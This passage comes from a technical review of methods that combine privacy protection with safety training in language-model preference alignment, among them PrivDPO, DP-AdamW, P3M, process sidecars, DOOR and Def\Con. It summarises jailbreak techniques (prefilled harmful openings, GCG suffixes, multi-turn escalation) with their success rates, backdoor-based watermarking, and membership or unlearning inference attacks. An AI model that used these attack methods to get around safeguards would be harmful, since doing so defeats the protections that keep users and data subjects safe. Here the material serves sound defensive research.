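| Method | ε | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on flipped labels, no correction | 0.5 | 54.6% | 58.6% | 59.0% |
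| PrivDPO | 0.5 | 56.9% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| DPO on flipped labels, no correction | 1 | 58.8% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| PrivDPO | 1 | 59.8% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | No guarantee | 62.5% | 64.8% | 66.2% |

At ε = 1, PrivDPO came within three points of ordinary DPO on all three models. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at ε = 0.5, it reached 65.2%, against 55.5% for uncorrected flipping. Most results come from a single training run, although the researchers say accuracy varied by only about one point in preliminary repeats. When GPT-4.1 compared the written answers at ε = 0.5, PrivDPO won 40% to 49% of the time against ordinary DPO on this dataset, so the privacy guarantee made the answers slightly but noticeably worse.

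Jiang and colleagues also checked whether an attacker could recover the training labels. They measured how much preference training improved the attacker's guesses on training pairs, then subtracted the improvement on new pairs. Across three datasets, the difference was 7.4 to 9.8 percentage points with ordinary DPO and at most 0.85 points with PrivDPO at ε = 0.5.

The comparison with flipped labels omitted the corrected loss described above, which makes PrivDPO look better than it should. Substituting the DPO gradient into that loss gives the same two values as PrivDPO, with the same probabilities. A developer could therefore get the same update by flipping the labels and using the corrected loss, so the experiments can be read as strong evidence for the correction on models much larger than GPT2-large.

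PrivDPO draws new randomness each time it uses a pair, so three passes over the data at ε = 1 add up to ε = 3. Flipping each label once before any training and discarding the original avoids this increase, because reusing the flipped label adds nothing to ε.

Jiang and colleagues avoided the leak in the finance experiment. Developers usually prepare a model for DPO by fine-tuning it on the preferred answers, which reveals the preferences. The researchers instead fine-tuned it equally on both answers to every prompt, so this stage used no preferences and none of the privacy budget. This may work poorly for safety data. If a pair contains a refusal and dangerous instructions, this stage trains the model equally on both, and the noisy preference training that follows has to undo the effect of the instructions. Fine-tuning on public safety examples would avoid the problem without using any of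 the budget.

The study didn't test whether this happens. GPT-4.1 judged answers to the Anthropic prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the researchers reported no separate result for forbidden requests and tried no jailbreaks. A model could win half of such comparisons and still fail badly on a few dangerous requests.

The guarantee also covers only one preference at a time, and Jiang and colleagues leave protecting all of a rater's preferences together to future work. If a rater judges 50 pairs at ε = 0.5 each, that rater's total ε is 25. Someone trying to learn the rater's politics could combine weak evidence from many of those judgements.

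### Private training on whole preference records

An insurer whose prompts contain customers' messages needs to protect the prompt and the answers as well as the preference. Chen and colleagues protect all three with DP-AdamW, a private version of AdamW. Developers commonly use AdamW to train language models, and it adapts the step size for each weight.

DP-AdamW starts from a clipped gradient with noise added, as DP-SGD does. It keeps a running average of these noisy gradients and another of their squares, and divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square. Noise inflates the squares and makes the steps too small, so the method subtracts the noise's expected contribution from the average square. Suppose a weight's squared gradient averages 0.01 and the noise adds 0.25. Without the correction, the optimiser would divide by √0.26, or about 0.51. With it, the optimiser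 divides by √0.01, or 0.1, and the step is about five times as large. The method also shrinks all the weights slightly to discourage overfitting. None of this weakens the privacy guarantee, because every step uses gradients that already contain the noise.

Chen and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on GPT-2, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek chat model with 7 billion. They trained on a public set of instructions and answers with human preferences, and a separate reward model scored the answers to 300 test prompts. These are the average scores for the Llama model trained with DPO:

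| Optimiser | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-AdamW | 1.60 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| DP-SGD | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.65 |

The results suggest that a developer can protect whole records at ε = 3 without losing any quality, and DPO scored slightly higher than PPO in nearly every setting. But several details make these figures hard to rely on.

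The model scored higher at ε = 0, where the training data can have no influence on it, than at ε = 1. The researchers suggest that at ε = 1 the noise still overwhelms what little the model learns, which would mean that private training made the model worse.

The paper is also unclear about how it calculated ε. One passage multiplies the privacy loss from one pass over the data by three, the number of passes, and explains that the usual, tighter methods don't directly apply because of how the researchers drew their batches. Another passage says they used one of those methods. The algorithm as printed also clips the average gradient of the whole batch, whereas DP-SGD clips each record's gradient. Clipping the average limits the influence of one record, but it also limits 256 records together to the length that DP-SGD allows for one, so the noise would be far larger relative to the signal. A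 model trained that way seems unlikely to match one trained without noise.

Jiang and colleagues got a very different result when they tried to protect whole records. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Anthropic dialogues using DPO with DP-SGD at ε = 16, a weak guarantee. Reward accuracy was only 55%, compared with 64% without privacy, and training took six times as long. Changing the clipping limit didn't clearly help.

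However, their setup may have been unfavourable. Their standard batch was 64 pairs, a tiny fraction of the batch size that reduced the effect of the noise for VaultGemma. They also used different optimisers from Chen and colleagues. It is still unclear whether a developer can protect whole preference records in a large model with acceptable trade-offs. An independent repeat of the DP-AdamW experiment, with per-record clipping and a published calculation of ε, would help answer this.

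Even a successful replication would not show that the model follows its use policy, because Chen and colleagues tested it on factual knowledge, reasoning, summarising and creative writing, but not on harmful requests or jailbreaks. Their description of the experiments also leaves out whether the fine-tuning before preference training was private.

Other researchers apply differential privacy before or after preference training. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) applies it while the model is answering requests. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses it to generate artificial preference data. Private synthesis would suit policy training because nothing a developer later does with the artificial data weakens the privacy guarantee. The insurer could search for a universal jailbreak across all the artificial requests at once, make as many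 passes over the data as it liked, and retrain whenever the model failed a test. But a pretext that occurs only once or twice in the real data would probably not appear in the artificial data, so the insurer would still have to write examples of rare pretexts by hand, without drawing on the private records.

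## Combining separate measures by data mixing, removal and conflict checks

A developer who doesn't want to risk losing quality through private training can keep ordinary training and add separate measures, such as mixing privacy examples into the preference data or removing a customer's records from a finished model. These reduce quality less than differential privacy does, but they don't guarantee privacy, so the developer has to rely on tests. They can also interfere with the use policy, because some ways of removing a private fact also stop the model from refusing to reveal it.

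### Mixing privacy examples into preference training

Yang and colleagues tested whether a developer can reduce leakage just by changing the mix of DPO data, a method they call Privacy-Pressure Preference Mixing (P3M). The basic training set had 500 helpfulness pairs and 500 harmlessness pairs from Anthropic's public dataset, and the other versions added 269, 538 or 1,076 privacy pairs. In each privacy pair, the preferred answer withheld an invented identifier, which for the insurer might be a policy number, and the rejected answer revealed it.

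The researchers trained two small Google models, Gemma 3 270M and Gemma 2 2B, for 100 steps on each mixture. Accuracy in the table is the share of 150 new pairs for which the model gave the preferred answer the higher probability per token. The last column gives the AUC of their membership attack on preference pairs, which they ran only on the 2B model. The figures are averages over five runs for the 270M model and three for the 2B.

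| Privacy pairs added | Helpfulness accuracy, 270M / 2B | Harmlessness accuracy, 270M / 2B | Membership AUC, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.9% / 61.1% | 46.1% / 44.4% | 0.804 |
| 269 | 58.0% / 61.6% | 44.1% / 43.1% | 0.608 |
| 538 | 58.0% / 60.9% | 43.6% / 43.1% | 0.629 |
| 1,076 | 58.8% / 59.8% | 42.7% / 48.9% | 0.596 |

The fall in AUC from 0.804 to about 0.6 does not by itself show a large gain in privacy, because the pairs under attack also changed. Without privacy data, they all came from the helpfulness and harmlessness sets. With 1,076 privacy pairs in the pool, probably about half of those attacked were privacy pairs, and on these the attack did no better than chance (0.493). On the harmlessness pairs alone, its AUC was 0.813, slightly higher than the 0.795 without privacy data.

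The change in the mixture could explain most of the fall in AUC. If 52% of the pairs under attack are privacy pairs that score like non-members, and the attack has an AUC of 0.81 on the rest, the overall AUC is 0.48 × 0.81 + 0.52 × 0.5, or about 0.65, even though nobody in the harmlessness data is any safer. Smaller amounts of privacy data also lowered the AUC on harmlessness pairs, to 0.681 with 269 privacy pairs and 0.737 with 538. But each source contributed only 17 to 55 members per run, so this is weak evidence of a real improvement. To find out whether Maria Keller is protected, the insurer should measure the attack on records like hers rather than on the whole mixture.

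Yang and colleagues also measured how probable each model found the hidden part of an identifier, given the visible part. On the 2B model, the average log-probability per token fell from −7.3 without privacy pairs to −31.9 with 1,076. However, the model trained without privacy pairs had never seen the identifiers, so the drop doesn't reflect forgetting. The privacy pairs put the identifiers into the training data and then taught the model to avoid them. An unusually low probability can reveal a secret, just as an unusually high one can, because an attacker can look for the candidate with the lowest probability. The experiment can't show whether this would work, since it didn't compare the identifiers with others that the model had never seen.

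A more useful test would be to plant secrets in the ordinary preference data, add privacy pairs about different identifiers, and check whether the planted secrets became harder to extract. Yang and colleagues ran no extraction test, and they say their results don't establish resistance to extraction.

### Whether privacy examples weakened harmlessness

On the 270M model, harmlessness accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added privacy pairs. This may be because the model saw fewer harmlessness examples, rather than because privacy training works against safety training. The added pairs reduced the share of harmlessness pairs in the pool from 50% to 24%, while the number of training steps stayed at 100. The attack sets never contained more than 100 members, which suggests that each step used a single pair. If so, the model trained on about 50 harmlessness pairs in the first case and about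 24 in the last.

Helpfulness accuracy held steady even though the share of helpfulness pairs fell just as far, which counts against this explanation. This evidence would be stronger if Yang and colleagues had reported the models' scores before preference training, since 100 steps may have taught the models little about either goal.

Yang and colleagues suggest a control that keeps the pool the same size by replacing some of the other pairs with privacy pairs. That would rule out an effect of pool size, but the model would still see fewer harmlessness pairs. Training for about 208 steps on the largest mixture would keep the expected number of harmlessness pairs seen at 50.

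The loss of 3.4 percentage points was also small, equal to about five of the 150 test pairs. On the 2B model, accuracy was highest with the most privacy data, although the three runs varied widely. Harmlessness accuracy was below 50% in every condition, so the models preferred the worse answer more often than not. These results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a model with working refusals, and Yang and colleagues did not try to jailbreak the models.

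### Goals that compete inside a reward model

There is stronger evidence that training for two goals can weaken both, although it concerns helpfulness and harmlessness, not privacy. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models, some on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, some on its harmlessness pairs and some on both. The combined set contained all the pairs in the other two, so the mixed models didn't lack examples of either goal. The table shows how often each kind of model scored the right answer highest.

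| What the right answer does | Harmlessness data only | Both | Helpfulness data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a dangerous request | 95.8% | 41.6% | 0.2% |
| Refuses an offensive request | 99.0% | 87.0% | 18.7% |
| Answers a safe request that sounds unsafe | 5.8% | 63.9% | 91.4% |

The mixed models still recognised most refusals of offensive requests but lost more than half of their accuracy on dangerous ones. In one of the paper's examples, the harmlessness model gave the higher score to a refusal on privacy grounds, while the mixed model gave it to the answer that supplied the information.

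Tanwar and Atanasova summarise the loss as behavioural retention, which is the share of test items that the mixed model got right out of those that at least one single-goal model got right. It averaged 62% on harmlessness tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. The accuracies in the table are clearer evidence, because retention makes the loss look larger than it is. If three models answered two-choice questions by tossing coins, the third would on average retain only 50% of what the others got right.

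To look for a cause, the researchers identified the neurons (the model's internal units) that were most active on each goal's data. About half were shared by both goals, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models cut accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons particular to one goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

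The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from single-goal models into the mixed ones. On harmlessness tests, activity from the helpfulness model and from the harmlessness model tended to push accuracy in opposite directions. On helpfulness tests, there was almost no pattern. This supports their view that the goals compete for the same neurons, but mainly on safety.

Privacy examples might reinforce harmlessness training, because refusing to disclose Maria's records resembles other refusals. They might also compete with helpfulness training, which teaches the assistant to give customers the details they ask for. Repeating the experiment with privacy pairs as a third set would show which effect is larger.

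### Removing private facts after safety training

Maria may ask the insurer to delete her data after it has trained the assistant to refuse questions about her. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (Sweeney, 2026) studies this situation in a model that first learns general skills, then learns private facts, and then learns to refuse questions connected with those facts. The aim is to turn the final model into the one that the same safety training would have produced if the model had never learned the facts.

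The simplest method, task arithmetic, measures how the weights changed when the model learned the facts and subtracts that change, Δ, from the final weights. This assumes that safety training left the facts' contribution to the weights unchanged. But safety training started from weights that already contained the facts, so it may have altered that contribution.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and learning Maria's records changed them by (1, 0). After safety training the weights are (2.8, 1.3), but without her records they would have been (2, 1), so her records now account for a difference of (0.8, 0.3). Subtracting (1, 0) gives (1.8, 1.3), and both weights are wrong. Subtracting 0.8 times as much corrects the first weight, but no multiple of (1, 0) can correct the second.

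Sweeney's method, the process sidecar, estimates the altered contribution as follows:

1. Go back to the weights from before the model learned the facts, and subtract Δ from them.
2. Repeat the safety training from there, with the same examples in the same order.
3. Subtract the result from the final model's weights and halve the difference. This gives J, the estimate of what the facts now contribute. In the example, the repeated training ends at (1.2, 0.7), and half of (2.8, 1.3) − (1.2, 0.7) is (0.8, 0.3).
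4. Calculate the correction R = J − Δ, which is (−0.2, 0.3) here. Then try 24 edits of the form "final weights − λΔ − γR", with different values of λ and γ.
5. Discard any edit that leaves the secrets too easy to recognise, damages general skills or makes the model refuse too rarely. From the rest, choose the edit that leaves the strongest preference for refusing.

Setting γ to 0 gives plain subtraction, while setting both λ and γ to 1 subtracts exactly J.

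Sweeney measured refusal by a margin, the log-probability of refusing minus the log-probability of complying. An edit scores 0 if it leaves the final model's margin unchanged, and 1 if it matches the margin of the model that never learned the facts. If those margins are 2 and 6, an edit that produces a margin of 5 scores 0.75. The table shows how much higher the sidecar method scored than plain subtraction.

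| Model | Gain in the first trials | Gain in a repeat with new data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | +0.438 | +0.402 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +0.347 | +0.323 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.334 | +0.235 |
| Qwen3 8B | Not included | +0.354 |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, or ten for the 8B model, and the sidecar did better in every trial. In the first trials, both methods hid the secrets about equally well. The AUC for picking out the true secret among 31 decoys was around 0.54, and the two methods differed by at most 0.034 on average. Sweeney treats an AUC of 0.4 as 0.6, because an attacker can reverse a ranking that is consistently wrong. An unusually improbable secret therefore does not count as well hidden.

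The reason for the gain is less certain than the gain. In Sweeney's theory, the edit with λ and γ both at 1 is the best first approximation. But on the 1.5B Qwen model, the selection rule always chose a γ at one end of its search range, mostly 2 in the first trials and mostly −0.5 in the repeat. Sweeney attributes this to curvature, effects that the first approximation leaves out. However, the rule favours edits that produce strong refusal, so the method may work partly by finding edits that make the model refuse more, whether or not they bring it closer to the model without the facts. The sidecar method also had 24 edits to choose from, while plain subtraction had only four.

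The insurer could more simply repeat the safety training from the weights that preceded Maria's records. This would produce the target model itself, using the same one extra run of safety training that the sidecar method requires. Sweeney edits the deployed model instead to preserve features that come from its particular training history. Those features may matter to an insurer that has built other systems around the model, but preserving them is a weak reason to accept a less certain deletion. Both options also remove everything else the model learned in the same stage as Maria's records, and Sweeney leaves the removal of several separate sources to later work.

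Even the target model would reveal something about Maria. It has learned to refuse questions about her, and an attacker can infer from unusual refusals whom a developer wanted a model to forget.

Ordinary unlearning damaged the policy far more. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the private facts less probable, scored between −15 and −55 on the two smaller Qwen models, meaning the refusal margin moved the wrong way by at least 15 times the distance it should have closed. NPO, an unlearning method described earlier, did less damage, averaging −1.33 on the 1.5B model. A tester who checked only whether the secret was gone could approve a model that no longer refuses. Sweeney did not test the edited models against determined attempts to extract the secrets.

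### Refusing and unlearning in one loss

A developer can also combine refusal and unlearning during safety training. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, propose a method called DOOR. For a forbidden request x, a refusal y_s and a harmful answer y_h, its loss is

−log π(y_s | x and the opening of y_h) − (2/β) log σ(−β log [π(y_h | x) / π_ref(y_h | x)]).

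The first term trains the model to refuse even when a harmful answer has already begun, because some jailbreaks supply its opening words. The second term, NPO, makes the harmful answer less likely than it was in an earlier copy of the model, π_ref. The researchers add ordinary training on harmless requests to preserve the model's abilities.

They object that DPO soon stops strengthening the refusal. DPO rewards the gap between the two answers, so once the gap is large, it hardly raises the refusal's probability any further. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made the refusal ten times as likely and the harmful answer a tenth as likely. DPO's push towards the refusal has then fallen from 0.5 to 0.09, while DOOR's is still 1. DOOR's push against the harmful answer has fallen from 0.5 to 0.24, and this weakening makes the unlearning less destructive than gradient ascent.

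A weighted version of DOOR gives more weight to the words that turn an answer into a refusal, such as "cannot". Each word's weight is the ratio of its probability in a model trained with DPO to its probability in the reference model, raised to the power 1/5, so a word that is 32 times as likely in the DPO model gets a weight of 2. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Original model | DPO | DOOR | Weighted DOOR |
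|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of a harmful answer | 54.7% | 21.0% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Adding an optimised string to the request (GCG) | 30.7% | 13.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Leading up to the request over several turns | 52.1% | 52.1% | 48.9% | 44.7% |

The method worked best against the kind of attack it trains on and barely helped against long conversations. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained no multi-turn conversations. With the weighted version, the model scored almost the same on a test of general ability but refused harmless requests slightly more often (44.0% against 40.9%).

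The insurer could adapt DOOR by treating any answer that discloses Maria's records as the harmful one, but it would then have to train on her records to unlearn them. Using invented records would avoid this, but the model would learn only a general habit of not disclosing and would keep whatever it had memorised about her. Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreaks, general ability and excessive refusal, but not whether an attacker could work out which answers the model had unlearned. In an earlier experiment, attackers recovered most of the questions that models had forgotten through NPO.

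### Predicting side effects from shared causes

Testing every combination of defences takes a lot of resources, so a developer would like to predict which ones are likely to clash. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan propose a way to do this in *SoK*, a survey of how defences affect risks they weren't designed for. (*SoK* stands for "systematisation of knowledge" and is also the title of the unlearning survey mentioned earlier.) They suspect that most side effects come from memorisation and from overfitting, in which a model does better on its training data than on new data. They list factors that influence one or both, then record how each factor relates to each defence and each attack.

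A developer can use these lists to trace a likely side effect. For example, differential privacy tends to leave training examples closer to the boundary between a classifier's categories, so a smaller change can push them across it. It also makes the loss less smooth, which helps an attacker find such changes. If the insurer trains its distress classifier with differential privacy to protect Maria's message, the classifier may therefore be easier to fool.

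The factors don't always agree. The table applies them to the effect of adversarial training on membership inference.

| What tends to go with effective adversarial training | Membership inference becomes |
|---|---|
| Training and new examples get more distinct responses | Easier |
| The model is larger | Easier |
| The model relies more on features that stay reliable in new data | Harder |
| Training examples lie further from the boundary | Harder |

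In image experiments, Song and colleagues found that the attack usually became easier, which no one could have worked out by counting rows. A developer can use the lists to decide which side effects to measure, but still needs to measure them.

### The Def\Con procedure

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, offer a quicker check called Def\Con. It predicts whether two existing defences will both still work if a developer applies one after the other without modifying either:

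1. Determine whether each defence acts before training (on the data), during training, or afterwards (on the model or its outputs).
2. If both act at the same stage, look at the later one. If it changes the whole model or dataset, it may override the earlier defence, so predict a conflict. If it changes only particular records or outputs, or nothing at all, predict that they are compatible.
3. If they act at different stages, check whether the earlier defence depends on a weakness that the later one removes. If it does, predict a conflict, and otherwise predict that they are compatible.

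Watermarking is a defence that depends on a weakness. A developer can mark a model by planting a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a chosen response, and later use the backdoor to prove ownership. Adversarial training conflicts with watermarking because it tends to suppress the backdoor.

Suppose the insurer wants to combine differentially private training with adversarial training against disguised requests. Both change the whole model during training, so Def\Con predicts a conflict whichever comes first. The warning is reasonable if adversarial training comes first, because later private training may weaken the refusals the model has learned.

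The prediction may be wrong when the privacy measure comes first, because hardening the model on public requests afterwards leaves the privacy guarantee intact. The guarantee fails if the insurer instead hardens the model on the customer conversations without adding noise.

Def\Con can also miss a conflict. It predicts that an output filter and differential privacy are compatible, because the filter acts after training and doesn't remove a weakness that differential privacy depends on. This is correct for a filter built from general rules, but not for one that checks answers against customers' records. Def\Con covers when each defence acts and what it changes, but a developer using differential privacy also has to check which records each defence uses.

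Duddu and colleagues first checked Def\Con against eight combinations from earlier studies. It identified four of the five compatible ones (80%) and all three conflicts (100%), for a balanced accuracy of 90%. A simpler rule, which treats defences as compatible whenever they act at different stages, scored 40%. Because they had refined Def\Con using earlier studies, their tests of 30 new combinations are fairer evidence. On those, Def\Con scored 86% and the simpler rule 36%.

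All 30 tests used classifiers for small images of clothing or faces. The researchers did not test the ten pairs in which both defences act during training, including differential privacy with adversarial training. They measured differential privacy by the calculated value of ε and did not attack the models to check it. Their tests therefore could not have detected a leak that the calculation does not account for, such as the one Debenedetti and colleagues found, which arises when developers remove duplicates before private training.

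Goals can be compatible even when a conflict is predicted. Duddu and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues that combines private training with a defence against altered inputs. Like the earlier method for disguised versions of a single request, Wu and colleagues' method averages over the versions of each example before clipping. This requires changing the training method, a step Def\Con is meant to avoid.

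### What a joint test has to report

To find out whether two measures interfere, a developer has to test the model without either measure, with each one alone and with both. Suppose the insurer gets these invented results:

| Measures | Successful jailbreaks | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4% |
| Policy training | 10% | 9% |
| Privacy measure | 40% | 0.3% |
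| Both | 22% | 0.5% |

Policy training reduced jailbreaks by 30 percentage points but more than doubled the leak. Adding the privacy measure then raised jailbreaks by 12 points. Anyone who compared only the first and last rows would miss both side effects and conclude that the combination had improved privacy and safety.

Each version that includes policy training should be trained on the same number of policy examples, or the developer may mistake the effect of diluting those examples for a conflict between the measures. The attacks should also target the same records across versions, with separate results for customer conversations and safety examples. The insurer would also need to report how often the assistant refuses harmless requests and whether it still does its job.

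The attackers in these tests should know which defences the developer used. Duddu and colleagues tuned their attacks on altered images separately for each defence and combination and reported the most successful attack, because a badly tuned attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Likewise, in privacy tests, an attacker who knows about P3M would look for identifiers that the model avoids, and one who knows about unlearning would look for unusual refusals. Any ε the developer reports should also cover the filters and the choice of the final model.

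The tester should then fine-tune each version and repeat both measurements, since further training can weaken refusals and bring back memorised text. One run could use a harmless customer task, and another public text that resembles the private records but contains none of the planted secrets. A third could add a few safety examples, to check whether they restore the refusals without making the secrets easier to extract.

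This second round can reveal a difference that the first one misses. Suppose two versions of the assistant reproduce none of the planted secrets at first. After fine-tuning on public text, one reproduces 30% of them, so it had only suppressed them. If the other still reproduces none, the insurer has some evidence that the secrets are gone from that version, although fine-tuning on a different dataset might bring them back.
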